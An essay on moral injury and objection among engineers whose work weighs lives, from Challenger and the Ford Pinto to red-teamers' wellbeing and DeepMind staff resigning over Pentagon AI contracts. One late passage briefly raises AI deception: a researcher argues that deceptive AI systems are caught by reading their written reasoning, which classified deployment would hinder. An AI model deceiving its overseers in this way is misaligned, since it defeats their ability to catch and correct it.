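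The study can't show how common moral injury is in business, because it recruited people who had experienced it, using advertisements that defined the term. People who faced the same pressure but weren't troubled by it had no reason to reply. The study also defines moral injury broadly. Much of what participants described was moral distress, although some felt shame long after they had left.

Nielsen and colleagues suggest that an experience injures people when it threatens their belief that they are good. This could explain why the same crash weight might trouble one engineer and not another. They also found that participants cared more about which value had been violated than about who had violated it. But managers were responsible for most of the incidents, so we can learn little from the interviews about an engineer who chose a weight freely and has nobody else to be angry with.

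Litz and Walker put continuing worries about distant harms at the mild end of their continuum, but these participants became seriously distressed by taking part, day after day, in something they thought wrong. An engineer who keeps tuning a weight they distrust could be in a similar position. *Beyond the Algorithm*, drawing on interviews with nine AI practitioners, finds that intentions to design responsibly weaken over time under vague policies and rapid development.

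### The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in unusually cold weather. They feared that the rubber seals in the rockets' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

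Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the seals could fail and kill people. After he testified to the presidential commission on the disaster, colleagues shunned him. He recalled that Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, hugged him afterward, and that nobody else showed him such support. He later described headaches, double vision and depression. He went on to lecture on engineering ethics.

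His colleague Bob Ebeling told NPR 30 years later that he still blamed himself. He believed he should have done more, and that God had been wrong to pick him for the job. Ebeling had retired soon after the disaster and spent years helping to restore a bird refuge near his home. This work looks much like the moral repair in the business interviews. Hundreds of listeners wrote to him after the broadcast. Their letters, and messages from people involved in the launch decision, eased his guilt in the weeks before he died.

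Objecting did not protect either man from distress. Ebeling seems to have judged himself by whether he had persuaded the managers, which he never fully controlled. Boisjoly also had reason to feel betrayed, first when managers overruled him and again when colleagues rejected him for telling the truth. His experience fits Shay's account of moral injury better than an account based only on guilt.

These cases are good evidence that an engineer can suffer for decades over deaths that other people's decisions caused, but weaker evidence about someone who sets a crash weight. The Thiokol engineers knew who was on board, argued about a single launch the night before, and saw the result the next day. A crash weight isn't tied to a single event on a known date, and the engineer who set it may have moved to another company before anyone dies.

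### A recall coordinator at Ford

Dennis Gioia felt far more distant from the deaths in his case, at least at the time. In the early 1970s he coordinated safety recalls at Ford, where his job included deciding which fault reports deserved attention. Some concerned the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire if the car was hit from behind. Gioia and his colleagues voted against recommending a recall. Ford recalled the car in 1978, after he had left.

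Gioia became a management professor and wrote about the decision in 1992. He had joined Ford as a young idealist who expected to change the company from within, and he later taught his students that Ford had an obligation to recall the Pinto. But he remembered seeing no strong ethical issue while he was doing the job. He attributed this to scripts, the psychological term for mental routines for handling familiar situations. He was tracking many possible recalls, so he looked for faults that occurred often and had a clear cause. The Pinto fires didn't stand out because they were rare and he had no proof of a defective part.

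He had seen a burnt-out Pinto, and it disturbed him enough to raise the matter with his colleagues. They then applied their usual criteria and reached their usual decision. This counts against the idea that engineers will take more care if they are closer to the harm. Unlike the videos of garment workers, the wreck did not change the outcome. Evidence of harm may have little effect if the process for handling it doesn't allow for moral objections.

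A more forgiving explanation is that the Pinto's engineers met the safety standards of the time, including those for rear-end collisions, as Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) point out in *Self-Driving Cars*. The philosopher Richard De George, whom they discuss, argued that engineers must meet current standards but should not generally have to challenge their managers' decisions, and that regulators should bear the main responsibility for correcting such problems. On that view, Gioia's office may have had little to feel guilty about. Borenstein and colleagues reject De George's position because companies that wait for regulators or lawsuits may act only after people have died. They add that standards for self-driving cars have lagged behind the technology, so an engineer who meets them has a weaker defence than one who met an established standard.

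Gioia's account best supports the expectation that routine makes engineers less careful. But it is one man's account, written almost two decades later, when he was a specialist in how people in organisations think. He may have explained his behaviour in terms of scripts partly because he already studied them. That explanation also makes him look less blameworthy than if he had noticed the moral issue and ignored it.

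### Kalashnikov's letter

Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in the 1940s and for most of his life said that he slept well. He blamed politicians for how people used it. In 2012, in his nineties, he wrote to the head of the Russian Orthodox Church that his spiritual pain was unbearable, and asked whether he, as a Christian, was to blame for the people his rifle had killed. The Church replied that it supported those who made weapons to defend their country. The newspaper *Izvestia* published his letter after his death.

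It is unclear how much of the letter was Kalashnikov's own. It was a typed page with his signature, and his daughter thought a priest had helped him write it. A priest might have supplied the religious language for guilt Kalashnikov already felt, or encouraged him to feel guilty.

If Kalashnikov's letter is sincere, it suggests that a designer can begin to feel guilty very late, over deaths that thousands of other people chose to cause. Engineers who write a casualty limit into software have less room to blame the user, because the software applies their limit to every strike, while a soldier decides each time whether to fire a rifle. But few people will ever connect a particular engineer with a limit, whereas Kalashnikov was world famous and the rifle carried his name.

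### How hindsight changes what people remember

An engineer may also feel guilty about work that managers kept from them. *Repentance as Rebuke* (Dekker, Layson and Woods, 2022) describes a safety engineer at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. He was the most experienced engineer in the agency's Seattle office and believed he should have helped assess the aircraft's new flight-control software. His managers did not involve him until after the first crash.

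He said the FAA expected junior staff to "sit down and shut up", and he regretted complying. After the second crash, he went uninvited to meetings about repairing the software. When a manager asked why he was there, he answered, "because I'm pissed". In 2021, while still working at the FAA, he publicly criticised it and wrote to the family of someone killed in the second crash.

Dekker and colleagues suggest that he may have suffered a double moral injury, from failing to act and from being betrayed by the people in charge. They think it led him to repentance and constructive anger instead of self-destruction. However, they worked from a newspaper's account of him and did not assess his health, so "moral injury" is their interpretation. The case still shows that someone can feel responsible without having written or approved any part of a system. An engineer who was never shown a dangerous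 threshold might later think they should have asked to see it.

Dekker and colleagues also explain why such feelings can mislead. Once people know that a disaster happened, they tend to link it to what they failed to do and overlook many other causes, some of which would probably have made it impossible to prevent. Their memories come to centre on what would have happened if they had acted differently, and an uncertain judgement comes to look like a deliberate choice to do wrong. Ebeling's belief that he should have done more fits this pattern. Hindsight could also have made Gioia's vote look like a more obvious moral test than it was.

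Well-known cases are also a poor sample. Suppose 1,000 engineers learn that their work contributed to a death, and 50 suffer moral injury. If ten of those 50 speak publicly, and only one of the other 950 does, ten of the 11 public accounts will describe moral injury even though only 5% of the engineers had it. Real cases probably have this bias, because journalists look for dramatic stories and people who felt nothing seldom write memoirs about it. Gioia is a rare exception, and he wrote for an academic journal because his lack of feeling had come to interest him.

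### People who test AI for harmful output

Red-teamers try to make an AI model produce harmful material so that its developers can fix the fault before the public finds it. They deliberately cause a machine to do something they find wrong, though they don't set tradeoffs. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or test models, and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming.

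Some red-teamers described what Zhang and colleagues call moral injury. One had to read white supremacist blogs to learn the writing style. The researchers also found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. A few spent time outside work thinking guiltily about past decisions. But nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare among survey respondents, averaging 2.56 out of 7, and average sleep quality was between fair and good. The researchers didn't use a moral injury questionnaire, and nine red-teamers are too few to show how common the problem is.

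Some of the testers interviewed worked from prepared lists of prompts. One found this reassuring because it meant "I didn't come up with this", even though the harmful output might be the same. The intermediaries in the shock experiments seem to have felt something similar. An engineer who keeps the default cut-off in a pedestrian detector could take the same comfort, because someone else chose the tradeoff.

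*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that employers should treat this strain as a workplace hazard. As evidence that people can react to simulated harm, it cites a version of Milgram's experiment in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave shocks to a virtual woman, although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when she communicated only through text, which suggests that a table of crash weights would disturb people even less.

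Pendse and colleagues say that red-teamers report nightmares, guilt and symptoms of PTSD. Some do, but this description makes the problem sound more widespread than Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about the work. One of their suggestions, peer support across companies, would suit engineers who work under secrecy rules. Confidentiality agreements usually cover technical faults but may not cover a person's feelings about the work, so people from different companies might be able to support each other without revealing anything secret.

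Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) report more direct measurements in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They asked 20 South Koreans who had attended less prestigious regional universities to spend up to 45 minutes provoking chatbots into insulting people like them. Distress and negative feelings each rose by about one standard deviation. Participants came to believe that others saw their group less favorably, but their own self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions worrying enough that the researchers recommended further support. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt that they were helping to protect others.

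Kim and colleagues had no comparison group and measured participants again right after the task, so the results don't establish lasting harm. They also excluded volunteers with certain signs of trauma, who might have reacted more strongly. The insults targeted the participants' own group, whereas an engineer who sets a casualty threshold is usually putting other people at risk. The most relevant result may be that distress and a sense of purpose can occur together. An engineer who believes that automated cars will save lives could still be upset by the weights inside them.

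Someone who labels data can have even less idea of how their work will be used. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), which draws on interviews with workers who organise for better conditions, describes a person who realised that data they had labelled might have been used to train AI weapons. They felt powerless and thought they should be "allowed to take my data back". The worker had not chosen any tradeoff and couldn't be sure the data had been used this way, but their reaction shows that learning a system's purpose can change how someone sees work they can no longer undo.

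### Strain that students imagined

One recent study offers only indirect evidence about developers, because none of its participants were describing their own work. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, asked 251 students at two European universities to read short invented stories about biased AI systems used for medical diagnosis or hiring. Most were aged 18 to 25 and studied computer science or related subjects. Each read two stories and chose from a list up to two harms that the system might cause to a particular person or organisation, such as a patient, a job applicant or the system's developer.

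Tantalaki and colleagues collected answers from students and ChatGPT about how problems with AI systems would affect their developers, and counted the two sets together. When the training data for a diagnostic system left out part of the population, 67% of responses said its developer would suffer "diminished health and well-being". When a hiring system was used in a way its designers had not intended, 56% said the developer would lose agency or control. The researchers write that developers "frequently reported" reduced well-being, but acknowledge elsewhere that the answers are students' perceptions and not first-hand accounts.

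Participants' choices may reflect the hospital setting more than their views about developers. In the medical stories, they often said that the hospital would have diminished health and well-being, even though an institution has no health. The researchers interpret this as damage to the hospital's reputation, but participants are at least as likely to have picked the option that mentioned health because they were reading about illness, whoever the question was about. The percentages are also unreliable because only about 16 people answered each version.

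The study shows that many students training for technical careers can imagine a biased system harming its maker. That expectation might lead them to take more care or to avoid such jobs. The study can't show how they would feel after their software had killed someone.

### How researchers could study these engineers

A direct study would need to start before anyone had died, because knowing the outcome can easily change what people remember. Researchers could recruit engineers who work on crash software, targeting programs or patient ranking, and compare them with colleagues under similar pressure whose work rarely puts lives at risk, such as building a car's entertainment system.

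| When | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Before release | Who chose, entered or approved each number, how uneasy they felt, and whether they objected |
| Every six months | Guilt, shame, trust in the employer, exhaustion, sleep and working hours |
| After a death linked to the system | What the engineer learned, who told them, and whether they think another number would have prevented it |
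| After an engineer leaves | The same feelings and symptoms, and the reason for leaving |

Recording unease before release would let researchers compare what engineers felt at the time with what they later remember feeling. The regular questionnaires should cover more than guilt. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* lists withdrawal from close relationships and a loss of meaning in work among the symptoms, and an engineer might notice those before guilt. Measuring exhaustion separately would avoid a problem in the research on drone crews, whose long hours could explain much of their distress.

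Researchers can't ethically arrange deaths, but they can compare engineers who made similar decisions that, by chance, had different outcomes. Two engineers might set equally risky weights in similar cars, and only one of the cars might meet an emergency in which the weight matters and someone dies. If that car's engineer became much more distressed than the other, the difference would probably come from learning about the death. If both were equally troubled, the decision itself would be the more likely cause.

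The study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of engineers with no link to a death have serious moral injury, compared with 15% of those who learn of such a link. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 2% of engineers learned of a link each year, about 10% would do so within five years, so the study would have to follow roughly 1,500 engineers to find 140 who had. No single team is that big, so several companies would have to take part.

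Companies may be reluctant to let researchers interview their engineers, because an engineer's confession of guilt could help a victim's family in court. Engineers would have the same worry and might hide what they felt. In the United States, researchers can obtain a certificate of confidentiality, which protects participants' identifiable answers from most legal demands. Interviewers would also need security clearance to study engineers' work on classified weapons.

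Keeping in touch with people who leave would matter most. Most people in the business interviews had already left their employers, so a survey of current staff could miss many of the people worst affected and make it seem that the work does little harm.

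## From unease to objection, resignation and refusal

A troubled engineer usually tries other things before leaving a job. Once they notice a problem, they may raise it with a manager, ask for other work or organise with colleagues. They can stop at any point, because someone fixes the problem or because going further looks useless or too risky.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) traced these steps by surveying 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewing 21 of them. They recruited through social media, programming forums and similar channels, and people with a concern to report were probably the most likely to answer. The results therefore show what kinds of concern arise and what happens next, but not how common they are.

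### What engineers object to

Military use was the most common concern. Seventeen engineers mentioned it, compared with 14 who mentioned privacy, 13 advertising and 11 surveillance. Five of the 17 had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones. Others had written training simulations for soldiers or a tool that finds faults in jet engines. Their main fear was that their work would injure or kill people. Only one person in the survey mentioned the safety of automated vehicles.

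Concerns were harder to resolve when they called more of the organisation's business into question. One engineer noticed an error in software that simulated construction cranes, and his company investigated at once because everyone was nervous about recent crane accidents. He had much less success with a client who wanted software to round down a property's map coordinates before deciding whether it qualified for insurance. The rounding would have wrongly excluded some people who needed flood cover. He proposed that the software give a third answer, in addition to yes and no, to send properties near the boundary for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

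His proposal would suit targeting software. When the casualty limit falls within the estimated range, the program could refer the strike to a person instead of relying on either end. A manager could agree to that without giving up the contract. But an engineer who thinks software should never help choose targets is objecting to the business itself. An interviewee who had worked for a payday lender said raising such a concern amounts to asking the founders to shut the company down.

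### Refusing the work

Some engineers got what they wanted by keeping their ethical concerns to themselves. A researcher who worried about surveillance told his managers that the team was too small to build face identification. They agreed to drop it and build software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Because he had given only a practical reason, the company had no recorded moral reason to avoid identification once it could hire more people.

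Open refusal can also work. A man who worked on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients, so he refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. It helped that he could point to a specific, immediate danger. An engineer who objects to a crash weight can usually only forecast how deaths will be distributed.

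Other engineers refused in secret. One deliberately wrote a bad program for getting past spam filters, and another only pretended to finish a task. Sabotaging spam may do no harm, but secretly doing careless work on crash software could kill someone, so engineers who set life-and-death tradeoffs have good reason not to refuse in secret.

A few engineers asked for a different project, which was easier for senior staff at companies with plenty of other work. One company let anyone decline to work on military software. An engineer who moved to another project said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." Reassignment can spare an engineer from acting against their conscience, but the people at risk gain nothing if a less careful colleague takes over setting the threshold.

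### Jobs, visas and the strain of objecting

Software engineers are well paid and have often found new jobs easily, yet many in the survey felt they could not afford to object because they had families to support or needed the income to survive. One interviewee found it easier to act after he received life insurance money when his father died. Another said that Indian engineers on American work visas often have very little time to find a new job before they have to leave the country, so they take whatever is available. After one person raised a concern, a director told them that their career in the aid sector was practically over.

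Both hostile and friendly managers discouraged objections. Some people found it harder to challenge a boss they liked, and one interviewee said remote work made objecting easier because he cared less about his manager's opinion. A close, pleasant team that sets crash weights may therefore hear fewer objections than its members think.

Engineers who objected also suffered. One interviewee spent several weeks in bed with serious depression after a failed objection. The engineer who resigned over the insurance software recalled vomiting in a car park before work because of what an employer wanted him to do. In later jobs he tried not to get too involved, so that he could leave quickly if someone asked him to do something unethical. His reaction fits Jameton's definition of moral distress, and his lasting wariness suggests that it may have become something worse. Speaking up did not protect him,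 just as it did not protect the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch.

Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics training should do more than help engineers spot problems, because so many who spot one lack the power to fix it. Their evidence supports this for people who already have a concern, as almost all their respondents did. But Widder and Nafus's interviews suggest that the division of work keeps others from noticing problems at all. Both obstacles probably matter, and a company that removed only one might see little change.

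### Project Maven and the 2026 agreement

Employees have more power when they act together, as Google's staff did in 2018. The company had a Pentagon contract, called Project Maven, to analyse drone footage with AI. Fortune (2018) quotes Google's defence that the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Many employees did not find it reassuring that a human reviewer would stand between the software and any attack. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, about 4,000 signed a petition and several resigned. Google decided not to seek further work on the project and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

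Google removed that prohibition in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, and on May 1 the Department of War named it as one of eight companies with such agreements. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), The Information reported that the agreement allows any lawful government purpose, while the BBC reported that it limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and requires appropriate human oversight. Both accounts can be accurate if the limits don't bind the Pentagon, and critics inside the company believed they didn't. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, called the limits "meaningless weasel words" in a post quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

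Staff protested again, but on a smaller scale. An open letter had gathered about 1,000 signatures by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune (2026). Another interviewee said that after Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. So fewer signatures don't necessarily mean fewer people objected. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind's British staff also began trying to form a union. Only two of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study had mentioned unions, and one of them had tried to organise alone.

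### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of trying to stop such an agreement from inside the company. In January 2026, officers from the US Department of Homeland Security shot two people dead, and Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. He first asked Google to end that business. When the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept all lawful military uses, he turned to preventing a deal.

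Turner doubted Google would care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. He thought it would care about losing a few people it could hardly replace, and perhaps about losing just its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In the pivotality model's terms, Turner was looking for someone whose refusal would change the outcome, because he believed his own would not.

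Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act. He also persuaded Dean and others to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival company in dispute with the Pentagon over the same kind of terms. In his own time, he wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on government contracts. Under the proposal, the chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for the division that sells cloud services. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days. Executives could overrule it, but any overrides would be disclosed to the company's AI staff in a yearly report.

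Dean met Turner for lunch but did not take up his suggestion of leading the review body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner never received their assessment, and Google signed. Turner had expected to stay a few months longer if Google had refused, but he wrote that he found he could no longer work.

Turner also explains why a group whose members are all willing to resign may not follow through. The company can offer a few of them large bonuses, and nobody knows how committed the others are. Suppose ten senior researchers agree to leave if a contract goes ahead, and the company will back down only if all ten keep to the agreement. If each independently has a 90% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all ten will is about 35%. Relying on one person avoids this problem but leaves the decision to that person's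 judgement.

Turner's account is one-sided, and some of it is guesswork. He infers from the agreement's lack of binding restrictions that Dean never threatened to resign, but Google might have signed despite a threat. Dean left in August, and no public information connects his departure with the agreement. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so internal objections were sometimes useful.

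At an AI ethics conference in Paris, Turner saw almost everyone in the hall raise a hand in favour of a statement supporting Anthropic. The association that ran the conference promised to poll its members, but then cancelled the poll and issued no statement.

### Sofia Liguori and others who were far from any weapon

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on sending power through electricity grids more efficiently. As she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel, she began to question her place in the company. Google has said Nimbus is not aimed at classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. Her last day at the company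 was October 20.

Liguori had not written a targeting rule, and her own project was meant to cut carbon emissions. But in an interview with Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, she said she felt hypocritical talking about the good her team did while nobody mentioned Nimbus. She described the project as "building the nice face of the devil". On this view, even harmless work far from any weapon contributes to harm by making the company look better.

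Liguori's case is strong evidence that distance doesn't always prevent guilt. It doesn't show that distance makes people more likely to refuse, because thousands of her colleagues were just as far from any weapon and stayed. But distance may have helped her see the company as a whole, since she had no military task to concentrate on. The military AI researcher in Widder and Nafus's interviews worked much closer to weapons and concentrated on measurable bias in his own module.

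A sense of betrayal may explain her resignation better than distance does. She told the BBC that she had lost faith in Google's commitment to its stated values and felt ashamed to work there. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security who resigned after the agreement, also worked far from weapons. TechRadar reports that he called his decision "unavoidable". In his letter, described in eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*, he recalled that Google encouraged open debate when he joined in 2017 and later dropped Pentagon work after staff objected. Both had joined a company that later acted against what it had seemed to promise, whereas someone who takes a job at a weapons company is given no such promise. Their experience fits Shay's account of moral injury, although nobody assessed either of them for lasting harm.

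Kirsch resigned earlier in October, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). He thought Google had no apparent right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little ability to see them. An engineer might therefore never learn whether their work had killed anyone. The BBC also spoke to several other people who had left DeepMind or were about to.

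Liguori said colleagues feared retaliation and that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Breese reports that Google later changed its position on silencing former staff. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, gives employees ways to raise concerns and has policies against retaliation.

OpenAI, like Google, lost staff in this way. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's own Pentagon agreement. OpenAI told NPR that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (Michigan Public, 2026).

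### Staff who leave over catastrophic risk

Other AI researchers resign because they fear that future systems will escape human control. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic for this reason, according to *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026). Coxon warned that the leading companies are racing to build systems they themselves fear could become uncontrollable. Biddle describes a wave of researchers who have quit over similar fears. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

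People who object to military use are usually worried about an existing contract and a customer who may use force under it. Their employer could satisfy many of them by cancelling the contract or adding enforceable limits. People who fear a catastrophe object to how the whole industry is developing the technology. If one company stopped, they would be almost as worried, because its rivals would carry on.

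The two groups also fear for different people. Liguori was worried about strangers in other countries, while an AI catastrophe could kill the researchers and their own families. Someone who leaves over catastrophic risk may be acting partly out of fear for themselves, so these departures are weaker evidence of how people feel when they put others in danger. They still show that some people will give up a job over deaths that are years away and may never happen. But such people often think about disaster for a living, unlike an engineer who tunes a car's position in its lane.

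Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak both for military work and for developing superintelligence safely. Turner connects the two concerns, arguing that one way to catch a deceptive AI system is to read its written reasoning, but that Google could not do this on a classified network and the military might not have staff trained to do it.

### Staying to have influence

Many worried employees stay because they think they can do more good inside the company. They argue that if the careful people leave, less careful people will make the decisions. Hassabis has defended having a say in such decisions, and says Google must work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

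Turner replies that the seat achieved very little. Hassabis was there for every contract Turner describes, yet Google accepted terms that Turner considers weaker than OpenAI's. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. This makes the argument for staying hard to test, because outsiders seldom see the harm an insider prevents.

People who stay can be more honest in their argument for staying if they decide in advance what would prove it wrong. An engineer might resolve to leave if managers twice overrule a safety objection, or if the company refuses to compare estimated casualties with actual ones. Without such a test, each compromise can become a reason to stay for the next decision. Turner similarly says that people must adopt principles beforehand so that they can't talk themselves out of them later.

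The argument for staying and the excuse that refusing is pointless both depend on who would take the job next. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that motivated staff could leave and be replaced by people at the start of their careers, in "a changing of the guard". Another described colleagues who ask what anyone expects to change at such a big company. One engineer in Widder and colleagues' survey turned down a contract, saw the company hire somebody else, and wished he had taken the job and done it badly.

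Engineers who leave are less certain to be replaced than these remarks suggest. One consultant in the same study believed his project could not continue after he left, because nobody else on it had much skill in software development. Another heard that the client had cancelled his project. Resigning is most likely to stop a small project with few qualified people. By contrast, the head of the data company Palantir said some of his favourite employees had left over its work for US immigration authorities, but the contract continued.

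### Companies and students who are less troubled

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) found much less resistance among AI companies. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers and interviewed 15 of them. No interviewee called the ethics of military use an absolute "deal breaker", but one used almost the same words about contract terms that would give the government unlimited rights to the company's technology.

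In the survey, 65% said their company was comfortable with the Defense Department possibly using its product for lethal purposes, 11% said it was not, and the rest were neutral. But several people from start-ups told Bowne that their companies would not want to provide technology for lethal use, even under human control. Someone from a large company said that supplying cars would be fine but supplying tanks might not be. So the lack of deal breakers doesn't mean that companies would agree to everything.

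Bowne's survey is weak evidence about engineers. He questioned people who win contracts rather than those who write thresholds, and they described company policy. Bowne is a serving US officer, and he aimed to help the military attract AI companies. Almost four-fifths of the respondents already considered the Defense Department an attractive customer, and companies that would never deal with it had less reason to take part. He also finished the thesis three years before the 2026 agreements.

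Bowne cites a survey by the research organisation RAND of technologists from Silicon Valley, defence companies and leading computer science schools. They were significantly more comfortable with military AI that soldiers supervised than with fully autonomous systems. This suggests that many technical people object to particular uses without rejecting military work altogether.

Future engineers may be less troubled still. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about looking for work. Overall, respondents ranked pay first among six factors and ethical concerns last. Some would have been proud to do military work. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48% had no concern about military use of their work and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned.

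When respondents with a concern learned that a company they had applied to was involved in the practice that worried them, only 55% said they would be less likely to apply for jobs there. Some expected the company to hire someone else anyway. Others said it depended on the project. One would not avoid applying just because a company sold cloud services to the military, and another would have felt differently if the company had made weapons directly. These students used distance from weapons to decide which jobs were acceptable, whereas Liguori came to think that her own distance made no difference.

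Many of the students were also desperate for work. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study recalled that programmers found new jobs within a week or two during the 2008 financial crisis, and thought this gave them a duty to be stubborn about ethics. Graduates facing a job shortage have much less freedom to be stubborn, so their choices may reflect their circumstances as much as their values.

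Students also seemed to underestimate each other's concern about military use. While 30% were concerned themselves, only 17% chose an answer that expressed concern when describing the general view in their field. The survey was small and its respondents volunteered, so the gap may not hold elsewhere. If it does, engineers may stay quiet because each wrongly believes that few colleagues would support them.

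### Who is left to ask

Surveys of people who do military work can make them look less troubled than engineers in general, because many who object never apply and others leave. In an invented example, 1,000 engineers have the skills to write targeting software, and 300 of them are uneasy about it. Of those 300, 200 avoid such jobs, and the other 800 engineers take one. Over the next five years, half of the 100 uneasy employees and a tenth of the 700 others leave. A survey of the remaining 680 employees would find 50 who are uneasy, or about 7%, compared with 30% of the original group.

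| Group | Uneasy | Untroubled | Share who are uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the skills | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Those who take the jobs | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |
| Those still there after five years | 50 | 630 | 7% |
| Those who have left | 50 | 70 | 42% |

In the example, surveys would find that 7% of current staff and 42% of former staff were uneasy, even though nobody had changed their mind. A researcher who saw only the first figure might conclude that distance had dulled people's consciences, and one who saw only the second might conclude that the work was unbearable.

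Unease doesn't always lead to resignation, because some people can't leave. One engineer who wanted to stop writing war simulations found that his experience made him most attractive to other companies in the same industry. Another, who wanted to avoid defence contracts, thought he might have to move to a different part of the country. People who stay for such reasons may be among the most distressed, and they may be reluctant to admit it in a survey their employer could see.

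Resignation letters cannot show how many engineers feel this way. The BBC gave no total for the people leaving DeepMind, and even with one, researchers would need to know how many people did similar work, how many objected and stayed, and how many left for the same reason without saying so. Some who write a letter may also have other reasons to go, such as a better job offer. About 1,000 people signed the letter against classified work at Google, and only a few are publicly known to have resigned over the agreement. But signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to leaving, so this comparison doesn't give a rate of refusal.

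When objectors leave, someone else writes the next threshold. That person may be less troubled by the work but no less careful. An engineer proud to serve their country might work hard to keep civilian deaths low, while one there only for the salary might accept the default. None of these surveys measured how carefully people did their work.
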